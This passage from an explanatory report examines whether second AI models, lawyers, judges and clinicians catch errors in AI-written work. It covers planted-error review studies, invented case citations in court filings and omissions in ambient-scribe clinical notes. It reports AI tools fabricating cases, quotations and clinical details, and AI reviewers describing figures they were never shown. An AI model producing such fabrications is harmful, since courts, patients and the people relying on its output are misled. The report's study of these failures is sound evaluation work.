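Unlike a citation checker, another language model could in principle read the draft and judge whether it makes sense. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of technical work in Korean: ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song compared ten ways of having models review the pieces, across 900 sessions.

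A new session of Claude Opus 4.6, which saw only the finished work, found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%) and missed 65. Two separate Claude sessions together found only 64, so replacing one with GPT-5.4 helped. But on the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. So the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, not from combining different models.

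The models, like the human reviewers described earlier, had trouble spotting omissions. In the four set-ups for which Song breaks down results by error type, the models found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions.

The 56.7% is also the best result from several possible pairings of the same sessions; the lowest was 44.7%. A program decided whether a reviewer had found an error, and it could give credit for pointing to the right line even if the explanation was wrong. It could also miss correct findings written in English, because it looked for Korean keywords. Results also depend on the task. In a small side test on 12 news articles, the two models together found 86% of the errors, though that figure pools three reviews by each model.

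Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used a task closer to a journal's work. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A careful reader could catch each error using only the paper itself. For example, an abstract might claim a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results reported 2.25.

When asked for an ordinary review, two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors, and neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. When also told to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures, they found more errors, but still only 22.2%. People also seem to find more errors when their task is to look for them.

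When the models had no access to the figures, their overall scores also did little to separate weak papers from strong ones. Both gave every group of unaltered papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, whereas human reviewers gave clear rejections 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Half of these AI reviews described the figures anyway, so an editor would have had to check the reviews for fabrications.

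Both models date from around the start of 2025 and were well behind the leading systems by the time the study appeared, so current models may find considerably more errors. Pixtral-Large also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although a human who re-examined 63 of its judgments agreed with 92% of them. No human reviewer saw the altered papers, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

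### Why a similar checker adds little

A second model helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. In Song's test, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors. They would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent, but they tended to miss the same errors.

Suppose a research tool fetches the Missouri law on sleeping outdoors but not the decision that struck it down, and then writes that the law is in force. A second model given the same passages will probably approve the answer, however capable it is, because nothing in them contradicts it. The second model might find the decision if it ran its own search.

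Models can also share mistakes learned in training. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had three wrong answers and the models picked among them at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so as the drafting and checking models both improve, they may share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

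An ordinary database search is a better second check for invented cases than a sophisticated model that doesn't look cases up. An invented case will normally be missing from the database whichever model wrote the brief, while a second model may make the same mistake as the first. But a search can't assess the brief's argument.

AI checkers also raise false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. In Song's test, reviewers from other developers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error, nearly four per review, though some may have been genuine unplanted errors. Severity labels were little help in sorting them, since the reviewers marked more than half as major or critical. In 136 cases, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool connected with the drafting model as non-existent, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. An AI legal checker relying only on its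 training data could likewise flag a genuine decision from last month as non-existent.

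## How have invented authorities got past lawyers and judges?

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, became the first well-known case of its kind. Steven Schwartz did the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. According to Charlotin's summary, they blamed a research subscription that gave them little access to federal decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too and included more invented citations.

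Judge P. Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. He punished them for the original error and for standing by the cases after others questioned them.

Authorities are the decisions, statutes and other sources that lawyers cite for a point of law. Before an invented one can affect a judgment, it has to get past the lawyer who drafts the filing, the lawyer who signs it, the other side's lawyers, and the judge and clerks. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers caught the invented authorities. In later cases, people at each of these stages have missed them.

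### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, started his database in April 2025 because he found little data on how often AI fabrications reached the courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, had downloaded the entries six weeks earlier and found 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American.

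Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and found or implied that a party had relied on material the software made up. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call. In some of the decisions, the court issued only a warning rather than a punishment.

Most of the American entries concern people without a lawyer, who were not qualified reviewers in any ordinary sense. Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries (59%) and 587 that involve lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

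None of this shows how often lawyers fail to catch an invented case. The database omits inventions that nobody noticed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, adds that some courts notice a fake and don't mention it, and that most state trial courts announce a result without a detailed written order. The database also omits AI-assisted filings with correct citations, including those in which a lawyer found and removed a fake in the draft.

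Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, and arrives at a rate of one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the 955 are only the ones somebody caught. The 40 million figure is just as much of a problem, because nobody knows in how many of those cases a lawyer used AI, and many will have ended without anyone writing a brief.

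The same count could result from very different rates of filings with fakes. The 361 entries for 2026 could come from 36,100 AI-assisted filings, if 1% contained a fake and courts wrote about every one. They could also come from 3.6 million filings, if 0.1% contained a fake and courts wrote about a tenth of them. Even knowing the true rate wouldn't tell us what share of fakes lawyers caught before filing, because nobody knows how many the drafts contained.

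Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". He told Robert he had logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That may be right, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. If he sorts cases by decision date, his database has 1,390 from 2026, including 117 so far from the fourth quarter, and 944 from earlier years. Yet at the end of December 2025 it held only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the third-quarter count may grow in the same way. Judges may also have stopped remarking on something they now see every week.

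The mix of errors in the database is no more reliable a guide to what lawyers miss. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that a company called LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors. Of these, 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. But misrepresentations are harder to notice than invented cases. Suppose courts spot 80% of invented cases and only 20% of misrepresentations (both figures are made up). Misrepresentations would then be about twice as common in filings as invented cases, although they appear half as often in the data. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

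Charlotin's database includes hardly any omissions, because its categories cover authorities that are invented, misquoted, misrepresented or out of date. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites research in which AI-written briefs dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or needlessly conceded points. A lawyer who missed such an error would probably never appear in the database.

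### A lawyer who cross-checked but did not look up the cases

One of the most detailed court orders behind the entries is by Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in the federal court in Manhattan. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants, and asked the court on 20 June 2025 to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors in his brief. At least 13 of the cases he cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

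Feldman replied that some of the citations came from a collection he had built while subscribing to a legal research service, which he had since dropped because of its cost. He had used public search engines and vLex, a research service with some AI functions, for "citation formatting and cross-checking", and they had not flagged the errors. He regarded this as a check, but he hadn't found and opened each case. He then asked MacMull to "run" a corrected draft. MacMull and the judge understood this as a request to check the citations for him, and MacMull refused.

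The lost subscription explains little of what followed. In his answer to the judge's first questions, Feldman attributed to *Mata* a sentence that is not in it. The judge traced the sentence to a law firm's website with a Google search. In August Feldman cited a *Himmelstein* decision that does not exist, although he and other lawyers had cited the real one correctly in earlier papers in the same case. Anyone can also look up a citation for free on CourtListener, the website of Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project.

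Feldman defended the *Himmelstein* citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that listed a real case with a similar name. He argued that this showed his citation existed. But the volume, page and year did not match, and the real case was about credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was discussing. As in *Hill v. Workday*, a search for the name alone could make the fake citation look real.

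Failla objected to Feldman repeatedly filing papers he hadn't verified, not to lawyers using AI for research. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client without deciding whether its arguments had merit.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in a Louisiana case noticed fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented. The EU's labelling exemption would lapse after an unreviewed change like this. A signature on an American brief also covers the final version, but it doesn't show which version anyone read.

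### Two law firms that relied on each other

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the Central District of California (2025), two firms represented the same client. A lawyer at Ellis George used various AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers there copied its research into the brief. They did not know AI had produced it and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, at least two of the authorities did not exist, and several quotations were false.

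This is a familiar weakness of double-checking. The K&L Gates lawyers received the outline from a fellow lawyer, so they had good reason to think someone competent had already read the cases. The effect was presumably stronger than in the text-checking study Cymek describes, because the lawyers were using a colleague's research and may not have seen themselves as reviewers.

Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, could not confirm two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers about them. Later that day they sent him a new version of the brief that left out those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other errors. They thanked him for catching two citations that had been "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. Two invented cases in a ten-page brief were a strong reason to check the other 25 citations,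 but the lawyers treated Wilner's email as a complete list of corrections.

Wilner wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he looked them up to learn more. If he hadn't, he might have included them in a judicial order. State Farm's lawyers could not have warned him in a reply, because both sides had filed their briefs at the same time.

He also remarked that the false material was not far wrong about the law. Wilner rejected this as an excuse, but it helps to explain how such errors get past experienced people. A lawyer who knows the field will question a citation that supports a surprising rule, but that knowledge doesn't help when the rule is roughly right and only the source is false.

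### What the other side's lawyers catch

In most lawsuits, opposing lawyers read every filing, and unlike many reviewers, they strongly want to find something wrong with it. Sterz and colleagues would call this a fitting intention. Opposing lawyers also do their own research and have no reason to trust the author. MacMull found the errors within two days even though he represented another defendant who also wanted the claims dismissed.

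In the bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings* (2026), for example, opposing lawyers noticed invented citations in an emergency motion and told the party that had filed it. That party then reported its errors to the court and credited its opponents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

The firm that filed the motion was probably Sullivan & Cromwell, which has practised on Wall Street for nearly 150 years. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that the firm apologised to a federal judge the same month for about three dozen errors, including false passages attributed to real cases, but the article does not name the case. Neither account explains how the filing was reviewed. It would be hard to accept from such a firm the usual excuse of small practices, that they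 have nobody to check their work.

Greenberg Traurig contrasts this with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026. A lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation, and the opposing lawyers had not noticed. The errors were in the brief's section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeal court will re-examine the decision below. The two sides agreed on that standard. Opposing lawyers mostly read a brief for points to dispute, so they have little reason to look up an invented case that supports an undisputed point.

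The court also criticised the opposing lawyers, though less severely, and imposed no formal duty on them to check an adversary's citations. Such a duty would make clients pay for the time their lawyers spend verifying the other side's brief, and a lawyer who knows that the opponent must check may take less care.

*Dec* also shows how an invented case can reach a lawyer who hasn't used AI. At oral argument the lawyer denied using it, and later explained in a letter that the cases had been copied and pasted from another brief. Nobody could find that brief, so the explanation is hard to test. But lawyers routinely reuse passages on settled points such as the standard of review. If one of these passages contains an invented case, every later user can truthfully deny using AI, and a policy that requires checks only on AI-generated text will miss it.

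Opposing sides cannot always check each other's citations. Blaze News describes a 2025 Mississippi case in which both sides cited nonexistent authorities, and the judge reprimanded both and cancelled the trial. A lawyer may also face one of the many people who have neither a lawyer nor a subscription to a legal database.

### False authorities in judges' decisions

A judge who relies on an invented case does more harm than a lawyer who cites one, because a court's decision binds the parties and other courts may follow it. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal court reversed a judgment on 28 May 2026 and sent the case back. Charlotin names both a lawyer and a judge as users of the AI material, one invented case and one misrepresented rule of law. He lists the tool only as "implied", so the decision seems not to have established which software, if any, produced the material. In *Payne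 v. State*, also in May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated an order after both the prosecutor and the trial court were involved in the use of false authorities.

Invented authorities can easily enter American court orders because judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. A judge who receives such a draft is in much the same position as a doctor given an AI-written reply. The draft also reaches the conclusion the judge has already chosen, and a professional has vouched for it, so the losing side may be the only one with a reason to look up the citations.

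Judges' own staff can introduce errors too. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both judges wrote that their chambers had issued the drafts before the usual review. Their account suggests that the errors got through because nobody had carried out that review, rather than because reviewers missed them. The parties still received decisions that carried a judge's name and looked like any other.

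It is unclear how far an invented case spreads from a published decision, because nobody seems to have counted how often later courts repeat one. In *Mata*, Castel's order has one of the fakes attached. Courts have cited the order more than 260 times, but UNC Law Library found only one later decision that cites the fake, and that decision uses it to describe the danger. However, Castel had marked the fake's text with a warning not to cite it, and a fake in an ordinary judgment has no such warning.

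### Which lawyers were involved

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from Charlotin's database in which a court or opposing lawyer had attributed errors to a lawyer's use of AI. The decisions dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn counted 129 firms involved, including two government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
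|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 or more lawyers | 11 | 9% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The software was identified in only 34 cases, and ChatGPT was used in 18 of those. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days.

The table does not prove that lawyers in small firms check less. As Pfefferkorn notes, small and solo practices dominate the American profession, so they would supply most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. To compare the groups, she would need the number of AI-assisted filings each produces. Still, a solo lawyer has no colleague in the office to check a brief, and a large firm may catch more errors before filing. But K&L Gates is also in the sample, so having more lawyers does not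 guarantee that any of them will check.

Pfefferkorn takes the lawyers' reasons from reporting by the news site 404 Media and did not tabulate them herself. The lawyers mention heavy caseloads, illness, caring duties, and misplaced trust in co-counsel, junior lawyers or support staff. Pfefferkorn adds that in many of the cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong.

Such explanations are weaker evidence than what the court papers show about who did what, because a lawyer who faces a penalty has a motive to choose the most forgivable explanation. Failla found that only a few of the many answers Feldman gave in court were true, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, denied using AI and told Nebraska's supreme court that he had uploaded a working draft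 by mistake from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline, as KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports.

### Which assumptions failed

| Case | Who let the errors through | Who noticed them | What the review lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | The researcher and the signer | The airline's lawyers | A source other than ChatGPT |
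| *Flycatcher* | The lawyer who filed the brief | Another defendant's lawyer | A look-up of each citation |
| Louisiana brief | The lawyer who filed it | A clerk, then the judge | Any check of the final version |
| *Lacey* | Lawyers at two firms | The special master | A check by either firm |
| *Prince Global* | The firm that filed the motion | Opposing lawyers | Not known |
| *Dec* | The filing lawyer and the opposing lawyers | The appeal court | A check of the copied passage |
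| Withdrawn federal decisions | Judges and their staff | Lawyers in the cases | The usual review before release |

These reviewers rarely lacked legal skill. Every lawyer learns to find a case from its citation, and Failla pointed out that Feldman had to know how to do it without AI. Some lawyers did not understand the software. Schwartz and LoDuca could plausibly claim this in 2023, when few people had heard of invented cases, but it is a much weaker explanation in 2026. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised it would not happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

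Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for misrepresenting a case but a poor one for citing an invented case. If looking up a citation takes three minutes and reading a decision takes half an hour (both rough guesses), a lawyer could look up all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief in under an hour and a half, but would need more than 13 hours to read the decisions. The judges' complaints mostly concern lawyers' failure to look up the citations.

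The lawyers in both *Mata* and *Flycatcher* blamed limited database subscriptions, but free searches can expose an invented case. Paid databases matter more for checking whether a later court has overruled a real one. In *Gharavi v. Google*, though, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, had reported. The court attributed the error to reliance on the service and refused to impose sanctions, according to Charlotin.

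The assumption that reviewers are independent failed more often than the other assumptions. The *Mata* lawyers asked ChatGPT for copies of the cases it had invented, the Louisiana lawyer asked Claude to correct its own quotations, and K&L Gates relied on Ellis George's work. The Louisiana reviewer also lacked authority. The clerk had found false quotations but could not stop the lawyer from filing another unchecked draft.

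Outsiders noticed nearly all the errors in the table, but court records can't show how often lawyers catch their own side's fakes. When a lawyer or clerk removes an invented case before filing, no judge hears of it. The Louisiana clerk's discovery became public only because the lawyer later filed a brief with other false quotations.

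## What happens when clinicians must check notes that AI has written?

Opposing lawyers looking for mistakes often found the invented cases in court filings, but no one reads a clinical note that way. The clinician who signs it is usually the only person who both heard the consultation and reads the draft, apart from patients who look up their own records. This matters more as ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, become common. About 30% of physician practices already used them by 2025, according to a commentary by Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), *Beyond human ears*.

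### From conversation to signed note

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes how AI drafts a clinical note. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript that labels each speaker. A language model then selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a note, sometimes adding information from the patient's existing record. The clinician edits and approves the draft, which then becomes part of the record.

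Errors can enter at both software steps. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) tested transcription on 12 recordings of medical students interviewing people trained to play a patient. They used NotebookLM, a general Google tool rather than a medical scribe. It dropped or replaced 3.3% of the words, but made an average of 19 errors per consultation that changed the meaning. The error rate was 7.2% for the patients' words and 1.9% for the students', and patients mostly describe the symptoms. In a dental test that O'Kane and colleagues cite, an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes.

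The language model can add something nobody said, attach a true statement to the wrong person, or leave something out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three from a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another listed an anxiety medicine that the patient's spouse was taking. A third left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. A scribe that only listens will also miss anything the doctor sees or feels during an examination but doesn't say aloud.

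### Why clinicians check against memory

Replaying the recording to check a note takes too long. Nolan and Burke's consultations lasted 14 minutes on average and contained about 2,200 words, so even reading the transcript would take more than nine minutes at an ordinary reading speed.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a scribe saved 7.1 hours over 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital, or about 1.7 minutes per note. If a doctor spent nine minutes reading the transcript for each note, the reading would take about five times as long as the scribe saved. The estimate is also uncertain, because the researchers calculated it from typical typing and reading speeds and allowed for one reading of each draft. On the same assumptions, typing a note from scratch would take 4.2 minutes, but O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations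 in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit a draft.

The recording may also have been deleted by the time a clinician checks the note. According to O'Kane and colleagues, products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy. In one study in the review, 81.6% of patients agreed to a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did when the explanation covered data storage and the companies involved. However, deletion also removes the best evidence of what patients said, so a rule such as Texas's SB 1188 can require a doctor to review the record when there is no recording left to compare it with.

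Some products offer a quicker check. Amazon's HealthScribe, which Topaz and colleagues mention, links statements in the note to the transcript. A doctor who doubts the aspirin instruction can follow the link and see whether anyone mentioned aspirin. But if the draft leaves out an allergy, there is no statement to link. The transcript itself may also be wrong.

Clinicians probably usually compare the draft with what they remember. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians assessed the quality of drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came more than 21 hours after. Those times are for a survey, and the physicians may have signed the notes sooner or later. Still, a doctor who finishes notes in the evening has to remember one conversation among many.

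### Error rates and their denominators

Published error rates for AI-written notes look wildly inconsistent, partly because researchers count different things.

| Study | What was counted | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences, in experiments | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Whole summaries | 2 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
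| Taylor and colleagues | Whole notes, in clinics | 41 of 356 (11.5%) | 64 of 356 (18%) |

The most widely cited error rates come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026), they are based on 12,999 annotated sentences from 18 experimental configurations. Serious errors, meaning those that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, made up 44% of the fabrications and 16.7% of the omissions.

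A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If a note has 40 and each has the same independent chance of containing a fabrication, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 ≈ 0.45

About 45% of notes would therefore contain a fabrication, and about 23% a serious one. But errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected and some would contain several errors.

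The omission rate is only a little more than twice the fabrication rate, but it applies to sentences in the conversation, which has far more of them than the note. If the 40-sentence note came from a conversation of 150 sentences, it would have about five omissions on average, nearly one of them serious, compared with 0.6 fabrications. Omissions would then be almost nine times as common.

A product in use could do better or worse than the 1.47%, which is an average over experimental configurations, including some that a company might never sell. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026) reports that changes to the workflow substantially reduced the errors. But these rates measure how faithfully a note follows its transcript, so they don't include speech-recognition errors. Those errors are more common in noisy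 rooms and for non-native speakers, and O'Kane and colleagues also cite higher rates for Black patients than for white patients. Asgari and colleagues also had a commercial interest, since they all listed an affiliation in the preprint with Tortus AI, which sells a scribe.

Newer models seem to fabricate less. Hudon reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found fabrications in 2 of 100 clinical summaries, omissions in 25, and the potential for moderate harm in one. If those summaries also had 40 sentences each, that would be about one fabrication per 2,000 sentences, compared with one per 68 for Asgari and colleagues. With only 100 summaries, however, the true share with fabrications could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 7%. The two studies also set different tasks, so the difference may not be due entirely to the newer model.

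Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe in real clinics. Over two months in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They judged that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm if uncorrected. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 such drafts. If physicians caught 90% of them, they would have signed about 40 uncorrected. If they caught about a third, the rate in the patient-message experiment described earlier, they would have signed about 270.

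The 5.3% figure may be too low because the physicians worked from memory and would have missed errors in anything they had forgotten. On the other hand, they counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, even when that was a matter of taste.

Doctors' own notes have errors too. Hudon describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues (2025) in which AI-written discharge narratives contained slightly fewer fabrications than physicians' narratives (0.23 against 0.31 per narrative) but twice as many omissions (1.75 against 0.86). The pattern may be reversed for consultation notes, where O'Kane and colleagues report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information and more likely to fabricate it. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the AI scribe's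 notes more thorough but slightly less accurate. A discharge summary has to condense days of records, whereas a scribe may record details that a busy doctor would not bother to type. A scribe's note could therefore omit something and still be more complete than the doctor's would have been.

### What clinicians change before signing

Records of edits show what clinicians changed in a draft, but not how carefully they read it. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited. They may still have read these notes, since raters found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. The physicians may have had different specialties and tastes, but it seems unlikely that they all reviewed with the same care. Taylor and colleagues did not match edits to errors, so the pilot does not show how many of the 19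 seriously flawed drafts the physicians corrected.

The Melbourne study had the transcript, the draft and the final version of each note. Clinicians made 872 additions and 271 deletions, and added a median of 50 words to drafts with a median length of 168 words. In 722 of the 872 additions (83%), clinicians added information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out of the draft. Some of these additions may reflect a doctor's preferences, and the researchers used software to decide whether the transcript contained the information. One of the researchers was affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe.

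These clinicians were clearly doing more than correcting grammar, and they noticed many omissions. But the researchers counted only what clinicians restored, not what was still missing when they signed. The same edits would mean that clinicians caught about 90% of the important omissions if the drafts had 800 of them, but only 36% if the drafts had 2,000.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine. Tests and orders appeared in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", replacing a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug with a usable one. Changes of tone were rare. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many they signed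 unchanged.

The interviews in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* suggest that some clinicians protect themselves by using the AI scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. This is a sensible way to reduce checking if they are right about which sections are reliable.

O'Kane and colleagues cite a somewhat encouraging study of older dictation software, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's errors are probably harder to see, because it usually writes sentences that make sense, while a misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, as "one pump" did.

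### What clinicians say about their own checking

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, published in October 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues asked clinicians how much they check AI-generated text. They invited 315 professionals at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and analysed 126 responses from doctors, nurses and public health specialists. Of these respondents, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. They mostly used ChatGPT to write letters and discharge summaries, so the results do not describe ambient scribes.

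On average, these users said they verified 70.3% of the outputs line by line before entering them in the record. Users who trusted the software more tended to verify less. Thirty-six users (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. They said they verified 74.1% of outputs, against 63.5% for the others. As with the Indian law students described earlier, it is unclear whether finding errors led users to check more or checking more led them to find errors.

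The 70.3% is an average of the users' own estimates and may well be too high. The survey also did not establish what happened to the other 30%. Some users may have skimmed those texts because they were simple, but Stoiacovici and colleagues note that they can't tell this sensible choice from complacency. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

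Even when clinicians really do check every line of a discharge summary, this won't reveal a test result that the summary leaves out.

### Why omissions are the harder error

A doctor checking an AI-written note may well notice that it recommends aspirin for ankle pain when she never suggested it. If the note also omits the patient's weight loss, nothing in the text will remind her of it. She is most likely to miss the omission if she paid little attention to the weight loss during the consultation, which is also when an independent record would have been most useful to her.

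A scribe is also supposed to leave things out. Nolan and Burke's consultations contained about 2,200 words, while the median Melbourne draft had 168. Although the consultations were different, the comparison shows roughly how much a scribe discards. The reviewer has to notice an important omission among dozens of harmless ones. Even competent software may differ in which remarks it treats as important. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent.

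Developers can reduce omissions by making notes longer. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, longer notes had fewer omissions and more false statements, although the false statements were a much smaller share of the total. Longer notes also take longer to review, so a doctor with two minutes per note might catch fewer errors in a complete 400-word draft than in a patchy 170-word one.

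### After the signature

Once a doctor signs a note, other clinicians treat it as evidence. If an AI scribe wrongly writes that a patient has diabetes, as one did in the UC Davis pilot, and the doctor misses it, a colleague may copy the diagnosis into the next note. A scribe that draws on the existing record may also add it to the next draft automatically. If the second doctor is suspicious and checks the patient's record, the diagnosis will be there, so comparing the draft with its source, normally the best way to catch a fabrication, will seem to confirm the error.

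If an AI-written note omits a known allergy, earlier notes may still list it. But if the patient first mentioned the allergy at that visit, it won't be anywhere in the record, and later doctors can find out about it only by asking again.

Software that summarises old notes can introduce further errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on such summaries reported missing or confusing information more often than fabrications. One summary described a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as "severe". None of these studies traced a scribe's error from a signed note into later notes, so they don't show how often this happens.

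They also do not document a patient injured by a signed scribe note. The injuries that Topaz and colleagues describe come from errors by older speech recognition software, though an AI scribe could easily make the same ones. In one case, the software wrote "no vascular flow" instead of "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another, an error about the location of a tumour led to surgery on the wrong site.

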